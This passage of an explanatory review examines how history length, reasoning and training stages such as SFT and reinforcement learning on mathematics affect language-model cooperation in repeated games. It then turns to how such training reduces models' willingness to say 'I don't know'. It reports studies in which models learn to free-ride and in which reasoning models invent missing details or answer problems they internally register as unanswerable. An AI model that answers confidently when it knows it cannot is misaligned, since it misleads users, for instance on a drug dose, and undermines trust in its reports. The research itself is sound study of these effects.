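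| Model | 80 real rounds | Only 2 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |

The invented record was as long as the real one, so length alone can't explain the collapse. All five models also cooperated more with the invented record than with only two real rounds. They therefore cooperated more or less depending on what the record contained, an effect that removing bad memories can't fully explain. With forty real rounds and forty invented ones, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell back to 11.6%.

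In the tests by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, one language model repeated what was already in its context when the labels were neutral. Models do this outside games too. *DeLoop* (2026) found that in 71.3% of programming tasks, a model proposed a step it had already carried out, even with a blocker that refused repeats and returned the earlier result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models searching for promising candidates stayed close to those in their visible history. Hiding the history made them explore more, but helped on only some datasets.

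Following the record is sensible if it predicts the partner's behavior, and here it correctly predicted defection. But these agents had good reason to try to change that behavior. In the trust game, an agent that offers to cooperate during a run of mutual defection loses at most 4 points. Restoring cooperation gains 6 points a round, and with a 99% chance of continuing there are 99 more rounds to come on average, for a total of 594 points. One attempt is worthwhile if it has even a 1% chance of success. With two visible rounds, Gemma-3-12B's reasoning included the idea that a surprise cooperation might break the pattern. With eighty, its reasoning included the statement that "no change in strategy is warranted given the opponent's unwavering behavior", even though the opponent was a copy of the same model with the same record.

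### Short memories among long ones

Liu and colleagues also put agents with different history limits in the same game. In the trust game, a player with a two-round limit cooperated more than its partner with an eighty-round limit in all five models tested. For Llama-4-Scout, the cooperation rates were 32.3% and 4.2%. But the short-memory agent was always player 1, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the roles could explain some of the gap.

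The public goods game has no such problem. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a two-round limit played two with eighty-round limits, it contributed 37.7% of the time and they contributed 5.0%. Each contributed point returns half a point to every player, so these rates imply average payoffs of

short memory: (1 − 0.377) + 0.5 × (0.377 + 2 × 0.05) = 0.86

long memory: (1 − 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.377 + 2 × 0.05) = 1.19

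The short-memory agent earned less than its partners, and less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had ever contributed. Short memory helped this model's groups when every member had it, but hurt a member who was the only one with it.

Long-memory agents did not always lower a group's contributions, either. Llama-4-Scout groups with one or two such members contributed slightly more than groups with none, and only groups made up entirely of long-memory agents did much worse. Such differences can be unreliable with only three runs per condition. For example, GPT-OSS-20B groups with eighty-round limits contributed 5.2% of the time in the main experiment and 21.2% in this one.

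### Taking away the chain of thought

In a further test, the researchers asked for the action alone, without any reasoning. They most emphasize the result for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game with a history limit of eighty rounds, where it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. This is the largest gap at that limit. For the other models, too, the comparison uses the game in which reasoning lowered cooperation most at eighty rounds. The table also shows the game in which reasoning raised cooperation most or lowered it least.

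| Model | Worst game for reasoning, without → with | Best game for reasoning, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust: 100% → 6.9% | The other three: 100% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Traveler's: 85.2% → 8.0% | Prisoner's: 100% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Traveler's: 100% → 35.3% | Public goods: 0% → 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Public goods: 100% → 50.3% | Traveler's: 18.1% → 16.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | Public goods: 69.7% → 45.8% | Traveler's: 66.6% → 100% |
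| GPT-OSS-20B | Trust: 20.6% → 3.4% | Prisoner's: 25.3% → 20.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Public goods: 9.0% → 4.0% | Trust: 1.6% → 7.3% |

Across all 28 combinations at eighty rounds, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, the same in 7 and lower in 4. On average, it was about 10 percentage points higher without reasoning, and only five of the 17 gaps were larger than 20 points. So reasoning tended to reduce cooperation in these long games, but far less than the headline figure suggests.

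Removing the chain of thought didn't always prevent the decline with longer history either. When GPT-OSS-120B gave only an action, its cooperation in the trust game still fell from 90.6% with two rounds of history to 1.6% with eighty. The GPT-OSS models are the only ones in the study trained as reasoning models, so they may have reasoned before giving the action anyway.

The results without reasoning also look odd at a limit of three rounds. In the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B contributed 79.2% of the time at that limit and 0% at every other limit. Several other models make similar jumps, each to roughly their figure with reasoning. The runs with and without reasoning may have been mixed up at that limit, though this wouldn't affect the comparison at eighty rounds.

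The quick answers that look best here seem to be fixed habits, which happen to work well when the partner is a copy with the same habit. Without reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in three of the games, even when it could see no history and its partner therefore couldn't reward it. Gemma-3-12B almost always claimed 5 in the traveler's dilemma and almost never cooperated in the public goods or trust games, whatever the history limit (apart from the odd results at three rounds).

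*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* found similar habits in small models that answered with a single letter. Qwen-2.5-7B saw the full record of play with a fixed partner and cooperated in all 100 rounds. It did the same after the researchers told it that its partner would keep changing. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Microsoft's Phi model instead cooperated more with changing partners, 50% of the time compared with 28% with a fixed one.

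### Training a model to look ahead

Liu and colleagues noticed that agents in the ten stable combinations wrote more about the future, using words such as "long-term" and "signal", and relatively less about risk and past patterns. This way of writing could have caused their cooperation or just described it, since a cooperating agent has more cooperation to write about. To find out, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game. With help from another language model, they had chosen examples that looked ahead, were coherent and referred to the actual history.

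| Game, at 80 rounds | Mistral-7B before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |

The model learned something that carried over to three games it hadn't trained on. The traveler's dilemma is the best evidence that the model learned more than a habit of choosing the same label. The cooperative action was labeled A0 in the training examples, but in the traveler's dilemma A0 is the lowest claim and A3 the highest, so always choosing A0 would mean always making the lowest claim.

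It is less clear that the model learned to reason about the future. The researchers didn't select examples by the action chosen, but 98% of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation. A model could learn from them that looking ahead leads to cooperation when partners respond, or just that cooperation is the right answer. Its scores against copies of itself can't show which it learned, because a careful reciprocator and an unconditional cooperator would both score close to 100%.

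A match against a constant defector would show within a few rounds whether the fine-tuned model looks ahead or cooperates unconditionally, but Liu and colleagues report no such match. They also report no test of the model in a one-shot game, where looking ahead gives no reason to cooperate. In the traveler's dilemma, at some history limits, 12 to 25% of runs ended in a race to undercut, which unconditional cooperators would never start. This is one hint that the model still responds to its partners. The experiment is good evidence that a little training can raise cooperation, but it remains weak evidence that the training made the model wiser until someone tests the model against a defector.

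### People who can see only a few meetings

In *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021) controlled how much people could know about their history with a partner. They put 368 students in anonymous groups of eight and gave each student a random partner from the group in each of 150 rounds. Students couldn't tell who their partner was, so they couldn't use their own memory of that person's choices. Instead, the screen showed both players' choices from their last zero to four meetings, depending on the session.

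Cooperation started at about 50%. It fell to about 10% among people who saw no record of past meetings, but eventually rose above 50% among those who saw any record. It was highest, at about 60%, among people who could see two meetings. This was significantly higher than with zero or four meetings, but Ma and colleagues don't report a significant difference from one or three.

They explain the peak by two opposing effects. A longer record of unbroken cooperation made people less likely to cheat. But people reacted more strongly to additional defections than to additional cooperation, so a longer mixed record put them off more. In their model, a conditional cooperator who sees that the partner cooperated in *n* of the last *L* meetings cooperates with probability

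(*n*/*L*)^(0.0969*L*) × (1 − 0.3001^*L*)

If the partner always cooperated, this gives 91% for two meetings and 99% for four. If the partner cooperated half the time, it gives 80% and 76%. The model reproduces the peak, but Ma and colleagues chose its two constants to fit the cooperation rates they were explaining, so that match is only modest support for the model.

*The Memory Curse* cites this experiment as showing that past noise overwhelms people with long memories. Participants saw at most four meetings, which is unlikely to overwhelm anyone, and the drop from two to four seems to have been only about ten points. In both experiments, a little memory was much better than none, but the human one provides little evidence about eighty rounds.

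### Less is more, or bad reading?

Theoretical results on how much memory is best are mixed. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horvath, Kovarik and Mengel) found that strongly limited memory leads to more cooperation in simulated networks. *Cooperation in Society*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that strategies using more of a partner's past moves produce more cooperation, especially if they use the whole sequence instead of counting how often the partner cooperated. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) found that players with simpler strategies often beat those with more complex ones, although everyone does best if all use the complex ones.

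Even very short records can make language models cooperate less. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) had 100 agents based on Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a plane and play a prisoner's dilemma with nearby agents. Agents with assigned personalities cooperated 90% of the time with no memory, but only 8% when they could see their last three meetings with each neighbor. Without the personalities, cooperation fell from 96% to 51%. Agents cooperated most without memory, which seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but these agents could still see each neighbor's current strategy, so they were closer to having a one-round record than none. Three lines per neighbor is also too little text for length alone to explain the drop. As the record grew, the agents focused more on past defections in their explanations.

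A long record can also mislead a model in the opposite direction. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) matched Meta's Llama 2 with a player that always defected. When Llama 2 could see only the last ten rounds, it learned to defect and kept defecting. With the full record, it learned to defect within about ten rounds, but then drifted back toward cooperation and was cooperating fully after round 50. It answered most questions about past moves and totals correctly, so an inability to read the record doesn't fully explain the drift. The length of the record made no difference to how Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 behaved.

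This is mostly a fault in how models use records. In statistical less-is-more cases, a simple rule beats a flexible one because scarce data would mislead the flexible rule. These agents had plenty of data, and those stuck in mutual defection predicted their partners correctly. Their mistake was to treat their partners' defections as fixed when they were partly responses to the agents' own. Some models avoided this mistake with all eighty rounds in view, so forgetting isn't the only remedy.

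The less-is-more effect that remains is a benefit to the group. It resembles Gigerenzer and Brighton's example, in which two tit-for-tat players earn more than two players who reason backward from the last round. When all the agents have short memories, no quarrel lasts long, which works as a crude form of the forgiveness that helps after mistaken moves. But an agent that remembers only two rounds can't recognize a partner who cheats in every third round, because it remembers only cooperation each time the partner is about to cheat.

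## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks reduce cooperation?

Most of the models in the memory experiments had finished their training, so the experiments couldn't show which stage of training made long records harmful. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual training for reasoning models, is an obvious candidate, since most of the early reasoning models in Li and Shirado's games defected far more than ordinary models. The most direct evidence comes from two families of models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the remaining cooperation almost disappeared in one family but hardly changed in the other.

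### How the training works

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which developers now also use for RLVR. It treats each question as follows:

1. The model writes a group of different answers to the same question.
2. Each answer gets a score.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is the answer's "advantage".
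4. The program adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the simplest scoring rule for RLVR, in which an answer scores 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. With eight answers to a question, the advantages are:

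| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces a rare success, and the model learns nothing from a question it always or never solves. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless remark, training makes that remark more likely too.

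According to *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GRPO can use scores from fixed rules or from a learned model, so developers can also use it for RLHF.

When a model is trained on mathematics problems, a correct answer scores 1 regardless of how it affects anyone else, and there is no partner who could return a favor. The training doesn't directly reward or penalize cooperation, so any change in cooperation must be a side effect.

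### Why cooperation might fall anyway

One explanation is that training on thousands of problems with one right answer gives the model a habit of seeking the highest score, so it may treat a game as another such problem and maximize its own points. If so, cooperation should fall during reinforcement learning, mainly in games where defecting earns the player more, and should survive in games where cooperating earns more.

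A rival explanation is general drift, in which training on any task changes the weights that also produce the model's behavior in games. If drift is the cause, cooperation should change more when training changes the model more, but it could just as easily rise as fall.

The loss of cooperation could also come from imitation during supervised fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually train a model on worked solutions, which set out the quantities, compare them and settle on an answer. A model that copies this style might apply it to a game's payoffs. If so, most of the loss should appear before reinforcement learning starts.

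### Cooperation at three stages of training

In *COOPSHIFT*, a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which cooperation changes. They tested 21 models, three from each of seven lineages: the base model, the model after SFT, and a model after one further kind of training. Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds, seeing at most the last two rounds in some runs and at most the last forty in others. As in the earlier study, the prompts stated a 99% chance of another round and set a long-run goal, and every model wrote a rationale before choosing.

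Averaged over the six games with only two actions, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after SFT and 11 points after the later training. SFT accounts for about 7 of the 10 extra points, but the spread of results across only seven lineages gives a 95% interval from just above zero to about 14 points. The 3 points added by the later training could be chance.

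This average is weak evidence about RLVR, because only one of the seven lineages, DeepSeekMath, used reinforcement learning on mathematics in its later stage. Four used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and two used RLHF.

Overall levels of cooperation differed much more than these history effects did. The next table shows averages over the four main payoff settings in each game, with forty visible rounds. For the traveler's dilemma, it shows the average claim, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 100 (highest).

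| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | After SFT | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Common pool | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit the other two players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for something everyone gets | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |
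| Traveler's dilemma | Claim more | 40 | 67 | 62 |

Taken at face value, SFT destroys a great deal of cooperation everywhere except in the traveler's dilemma, where it adds some.

### Were the base models cooperating?

That reading assumes base models choose to cooperate, but the separate lineages give reason to doubt this. The next table shows contributions in the public goods game at the most favorable payoffs, where each contributed point returns 0.8 points to every player.

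| Lineage | Later training | Base | After SFT | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | Preference pairs | 99.8% | 40.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeekMath | Mathematics | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama/Tülu | Preference pairs | 98.5% | 50.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral/Zephyr | Preference pairs | 47.9% | 56.8% | 90.6% |
| InternLM2 | RLHF | 36.9% | 46.4% | 54.4% |
| OLMo | Preference pairs | 20.3% | 8.5% | 16.1% |
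| Nemotron-Cascade | RLHF | 16.8% | 63.9% | 50.7% |

Three base models contributed almost every time at every payoff, even when each contributed point returned only 0.4. The length of the visible history made almost no difference to their cooperation overall. This could be unconditional generosity or a habit of picking the first option on the list.

The traveler's dilemma points to the second possibility. SmolLM2's base model cooperated more than 99% of the time in the public goods, common-pool, donation, volunteer and assurance games, but in this game it claimed about 4 on the 100-point scale, close to the minimum. *The Memory Curse* used the label A0 for both contributing and the lowest claim. If the new prompts kept that order, always picking the first option would explain both results. Liu and colleagues don't state the order of the options or whether they shuffled them. Reversing the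 options would be an easy test.

In the three lineages that started near 99%, average contributions fell to 42% after SFT and 28% after later training. In the other four, they rose from 30% to 44% and then to 53%. So the overall decline in this game comes from the three lineages whose base models may not have been processing the payoffs. If they weren't, the drop after SFT may mean that those models learned to answer the question, not that they became less cooperative.

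Some of the decline remains. In the donation game, contributions in the other four lineages fell from 23% to 19% and then 16% at the most favorable payoffs. The effect of long histories also remains, though it is weaker. SFT added about 5 points to the loss from seeing forty rounds in these four lineages, compared with 7 points in all seven. Models that always pick the first option can't react to their history, so including them makes the later models look more sensitive by comparison.

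### Do trained models calculate better?

After the later training, average contributions in the public goods game rose by about 9 points in the one-shot version and hardly changed in the repeated version. If training taught models to maximize their score, they should instead cooperate less in one-shot games, where defecting is best, and more in long ones, where cooperation can raise their score.

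Liu and colleagues also gave the models identical records of past play and changed only the description of the future. One prompt announced the final round, and the other gave a 99% chance of another round and asked for the most points in the long run. Replacing the first prompt with the second raised contributions by 2.5 points in models after SFT and lowered them by 3.9 points in models after the later training. Neither change is large compared with the differences between lineages. In the common-pool game, however, the second prompt raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 after SFT and 25 after the later training, so training seems to have made models more responsive to the future in that game.

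Another test compared public goods choices with and without a record of past play. A player who wants points should ignore past behavior in the final round, but showing the record lowered final-round contributions by about 16 percentage points on average after SFT and 12 after the later training, with large differences between lineages. Even when shown the record, models at both stages contributed about 35% of the time. The models seem to be reacting to uncooperative players more than calculating what would earn the most points.

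However, these averages mostly describe preference training. Only one lineage was trained on mathematics, so a habit that comes from that training would have to show up there.

### DeepSeekMath

The DeepSeek researchers fine-tuned this model on worked mathematical solutions, then applied GRPO to about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 answers to each. The table shows how often the model cooperated in five games, with forty visible rounds and the payoffs most favorable to cooperation.

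| Game | Base | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 98.6% | 35.6% | 3.8% |
| Common pool | 97.8% | 54.1% | 8.8% |
| Donation | 95.9% | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 97.2% | 45.9% | 16.5% |
| Assurance | 99.2% | 87.3% | 87.7% |

The first drop may have occurred because the model stopped habitually choosing the first option. The second drop is more informative because the model had already learned to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning removed about nine tenths of the remaining contributions to the public good, which is the strongest evidence that training on mathematics can reduce cooperation. The loss from a longer history also grew, from 5.6 points to 9.7.

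Reinforcement learning left joining unchanged in the assurance game but cut cooperation in all the games where a player can gain by letting others contribute. In the assurance game, a player who stays out gets 3 points. At the highest reward, a player who joins gets 4.2 if enough of the three players join, and nothing otherwise. When both of the others join, even a selfish player in a single round does best by joining, so there is nothing to gain from free-riding. Random drift wouldn't produce this difference between the games, and neither would a new habit of picking the second option.

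The rate of joining also depended on the reward, but it didn't fall steadily as the reward shrank. Joining fell to 61% when success paid only 10% more than staying out. At that reward, a player needed a 91% chance of success to justify the risk, compared with 71% at the highest reward. Joining was back at 75% when success paid only 5% more, though the results varied a lot between runs.

All this fits a learned habit of maximizing points, but the model did this badly. In a three-player public goods game with these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 12.5%, and the prompt set it at 99%. Three players who always contribute earn 2.4 points each per round, while players who contribute 3.8% of the time earn 1.05. Someone defending the model's play could reply, as with the all-o1 groups, that no player can earn more by changing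 strategy alone.

That defense fails in the volunteer's dilemma, where everybody receives a benefit if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer gives up one eighth of it. With three players volunteering 16.5% of the time, there was on average about half a volunteer per round, so at least half of the rounds had no volunteer and the players averaged less than half of the benefit. A player who always volunteered would have kept seven eighths of it, whatever the others did. Even a selfish player who looked only one round ahead should have volunteered more. The model seems to have learned to notice that it could free-ride, but not to check whether anyone else would volunteer.

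A simpler explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model's most common answer more common. Shao and colleagues found something like this in mathematics. After reinforcement learning, a majority vote among several answers was right more often, but the chance that at least one of them was right didn't improve. The training had mostly made the model choose more consistently among answers it could already give. In games, this would turn a model that usually keeps its points into one that almost always does, which fits the public goods, donation and volunteer results. The explanation doesn't fit the common-pool game, where the model showed restraint in more than half of its choices after SFT and in only 9% after reinforcement learning.

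The common-pool figures warrant some caution. The trained model showed restraint about 35% of the time at the two middle payoff settings and 9% at the two outer ones, although the temptation to take more rises steadily across all four. Liu and colleagues added the two middle settings to their original list later, so a difference in how they ran those games may have contributed to this pattern. But restraint also fell at the middle settings, from well over half to about a third, so the decline can't be entirely due to training making the most common answer more common.

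DeepSeekMath also isn't strictly a case of RLVR, because its score came from a learned model. The DeepSeek researchers trained that model to predict correctness, using answers that fixed rules had marked as right or wrong, so there is no evident reason it would favor selfishness. It could still have favored a certain style of writing, which a plain check of the answer would ignore. DeepSeekMath dates from early 2024, and its answers during training were limited to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Later reasoning models write far longer chains of thought.

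### Nemotron-Cascade

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent model, trained in separate stages for different skills. Nvidia released a version of the model after each stage. Liu and colleagues had seven of these versions, including the base model, play the same games. The table shows average cooperation across the public goods, common-pool, donation, volunteer and assurance games.

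| Stage just completed | Source of the reward | One-shot | 2 visible rounds | 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 55.4% | 53.8% | 46.0% |
| SFT | – | 39.9% | 55.2% | 45.5% |
| RLHF | Learned model of human preferences | 55.9% | 58.3% | 38.6% |
| Instruction following | Rules, such as a word limit | 67.1% | 64.5% | 53.1% |
| Mathematics | Correct final answer | 65.8% | 65.3% | 54.2% |
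| Programming | All tests passed | 61.4% | 60.6% | 53.4% |
| Software repair | Similarity to a known repair | 62.4% | 62.1% | 52.0% |

With forty visible rounds, cooperation was 53.1% before the mathematics stage and 52.0% after the last stage. Average cooperation varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs of the same model, so this 1.1-point drop amounts to no change. The programming stage lowered cooperation by 4 to 5 points in one-shot games and in games with two visible rounds. Chance does not easily explain that drop, but it is much smaller than the collapse in DeepSeekMath.

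Cooperation rose most during instruction-following training, by 14.5 points with forty visible rounds. This stage was RLVR, since a program checked whether each response met the stated constraints. Rewards from an automatic check therefore don't always reduce cooperation.

The higher average wasn't clearly an improvement, because after this stage the model cooperated almost as much when the payoffs discouraged cooperation as when they encouraged it. Cooperation was 12.6 points lower at the least favorable payoffs than at the most favorable ones after RLHF, 0.8 points lower after instruction-following training, 6.8 after mathematics and 12.6 after programming. These figures are noisy, but if the pattern is real, training on checkable tasks didn't change how much the model cooperated overall and made its cooperation depend more on the payoffs, which is an improvement by the standard of ecological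 rationality.

Opposite changes in individual games can also cancel out in the five-game average. SFT hardly changed this model's average with forty visible rounds, but its public goods contributions rose from 17% to 64% at the most favorable payoffs, and its rate of joining in the assurance game fell from 99.8% to 59%. Smaller shifts of the same kind could have cancelled out in the later stages.

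It is unclear why the two lineages differ so much, but breadth of training may explain it. DeepSeekMath had seen only mathematics since its base stage, while Nemotron-Cascade had trained on millions of conversations, stories and safety examples, followed by RLHF, before its mathematics stage. Training on many kinds of request may have taught Nemotron-Cascade to keep its behavior in games separate from its behavior in mathematics. Some versions of GRPO also limit change with a penalty that grows as the model's answers become less like those of the model it started from. This penalty is a weaker explanation because Shao and colleagues used it and Wang and colleagues did not, which would predict the opposite result. Wang and colleagues also applied mathematics training directly after RLHF, skipping the instruction-following stage, and got very similar results on mathematics. Testing that version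 in the games would show whether the instruction-following stage had protected cooperation.

### Does reinforcement learning change a model less than imitation?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a reason to expect the result in Nemotron-Cascade. For each of three tasks (mathematics, science questions and software tool use), they trained a small language model once with SFT and once with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They then tested unrelated skills, such as common sense and programming. When the two models performed equally well on the new task, the one trained with reinforcement learning had kept much more of its earlier ability.

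They explain this by how far each method moves the model's answers, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p*₀ is an answer's probability before training and *p* its probability afterward, the divergence is the sum over all possible answers of

*p*₀ × ln(*p*₀/*p*)

It is zero if nothing changes and grows large when the training nearly eliminates an answer that used to be common.

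One of their experiments used images of handwritten digits. The network had to name any even digit when the image showed an even one, so several answers were equally correct. Suppose that it starts by naming 4 in 45% of cases, 8 in another 45% and an odd digit in the rest. Both methods bring it to 99% accuracy:

| | Names 4 | Names 8 | Names an odd digit | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0 |
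| Reinforcement learning | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0.14 |
| SFT on examples that always name 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 |

Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and doesn't change the balance between them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network to copy examples that favor 4, even though 4 is no more correct than the other answer, so it moves the network eleven times as far as reinforcement learning does.

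The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also built a set of SFT examples that changed the digit network as little as possible, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. A network trained by SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network did about as well as that network. So forgetting depends on the answers a model learns, and reinforcement learning causes less of it because it starts from answers the model already gives.

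Many SFT examples now come from models that have been through reinforcement learning, which complicates the comparison of stages in *COOPSHIFT*. Nemotron-Cascade learned much of its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, which never contributed in Li and Shirado's public goods game. A loss of cooperation during SFT could therefore come indirectly from another model's reinforcement learning. Nemotron-Cascade's one-shot cooperation did fall by about 15 points during SFT, but its higher contributions in the repeated public goods game show that it didn't simply copy DeepSeek-R1's behavior.

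Wang and colleagues give similar reasons why reinforcement learning should preserve old behavior, except when the reward conflicts with what the model learned before. For example, RLHF cut their model's score on a test of following precise instructions by about 21 points, though the next training stage more than reversed the drop. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't conflict with cooperation in this way, because it doesn't score cooperation.

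It is uncertain how well this theory applies to cooperation. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether models kept their abilities, and an agent that stops contributing may still be able to contribute. They also measured divergence on the new task, but a small change in how a model answers mathematics questions does not strictly limit how much its choices in a game change. In DeepSeekMath's public goods game, SFT lowered contributions by 63 percentage points and reinforcement learning lowered them by 32. Proportionally, however, reinforcement learning had the larger effect, removing 89% of the contributions that remained after SFT, while SFT had removed 64% of the original contributions.

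In repeated games, a small change in a model can also cause a large change in the results. Suppose three players follow the grim rule and each has a 1% chance per round of defecting without provocation. Cooperation then lasts about 34 rounds on average, or 17% of choices in a 200-round match. If training raises that chance to 5%, cooperation lasts about seven rounds, or 3% of choices. In a one-shot game, the same change would only lower the players' cooperation rate from 99% to 95%. DeepSeekMath's low cooperation rates in long matches could therefore come from a modest increase in how often it defects without provocation, which could be measured from its first-round choices.

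## Does the same training damage other useful habits?

Training on mathematics can change cooperation only as a side effect, but it affects some other useful habits more directly, such as admitting ignorance. A model that replies "I don't know" fails the automatic check, even if it cannot work out the answer.

Losing a habit matters if the model's users get worse results, because then the training has removed adaptive behavior. If the model has only stopped doing something that people do, it may have lost nothing useful, since some human habits are mistakes. For example, people often say that the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs ten cents, when it costs five.

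### Why guessing never loses

With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess that has probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" always earns 0. Now suppose that a wrong answer also costs *λ* points. A guess earns

*p* − *λ*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is more than 0 only if *p* is above *λ*/(1 + *λ*).

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, penalty of 1 | Guess, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
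|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. With a penalty of 1 point, declining to answer is better below 50% confidence, and with a penalty of 3 points, below 75%.

In GRPO, "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer whenever another answer in the group is correct. The pressure against declining therefore comes from questions the model can sometimes solve, and it has spilled over if the model also stops declining questions that nobody could answer.

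### Fewer refusals after training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including many questions with no definite answer. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Guessing makes sense in a quiz that doesn't penalize wrong answers, but refusing to guess is clearly adaptive here, where a vet should ask what the dog weighs.

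Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining unanswerable questions. Two models with extra training in reasoning declined them 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They did worse even on mathematics problems with missing information, where they often made up the missing part. However, both were trained with SFT rather than RLVR, by imitating reasoning that other models had written.

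The better evidence about RLVR comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of training. SFT and direct preference optimization mostly made it better at declining, and RLVR then made it worse. SFT also made it worse on questions that lacked a key detail, like the one about the dog.

The ability to spot such questions seems to survive better than the habit of declining them. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models often expressed doubts in their chains of thought but left them out of their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but answer it anyway. A prompt describing when to decline also led to more refusals, few of them unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues still doubt that prompting can fix what they see as the models' inability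 to reason about uncertainty.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested reinforcement learning directly by training four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares the two kinds of training.

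| Model, ordinary → mixed training | Refusals, unanswerable word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
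| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The mixed training is still RLVR, since a program checks for the exact phrase. Automatic rewards therefore don't have to remove the habit of declining. The damage came from a training set in which declining was never the right answer. The mixed training did reduce accuracy somewhat, and the smallest model didn't learn much until about 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

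The results on factual questions may look better than they are. Shi and colleagues tested only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined 99% of them might also have declined many answerable ones. The accuracy figures rule this out for mathematics.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, with the reward

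*C* − (*q* − *C*)²

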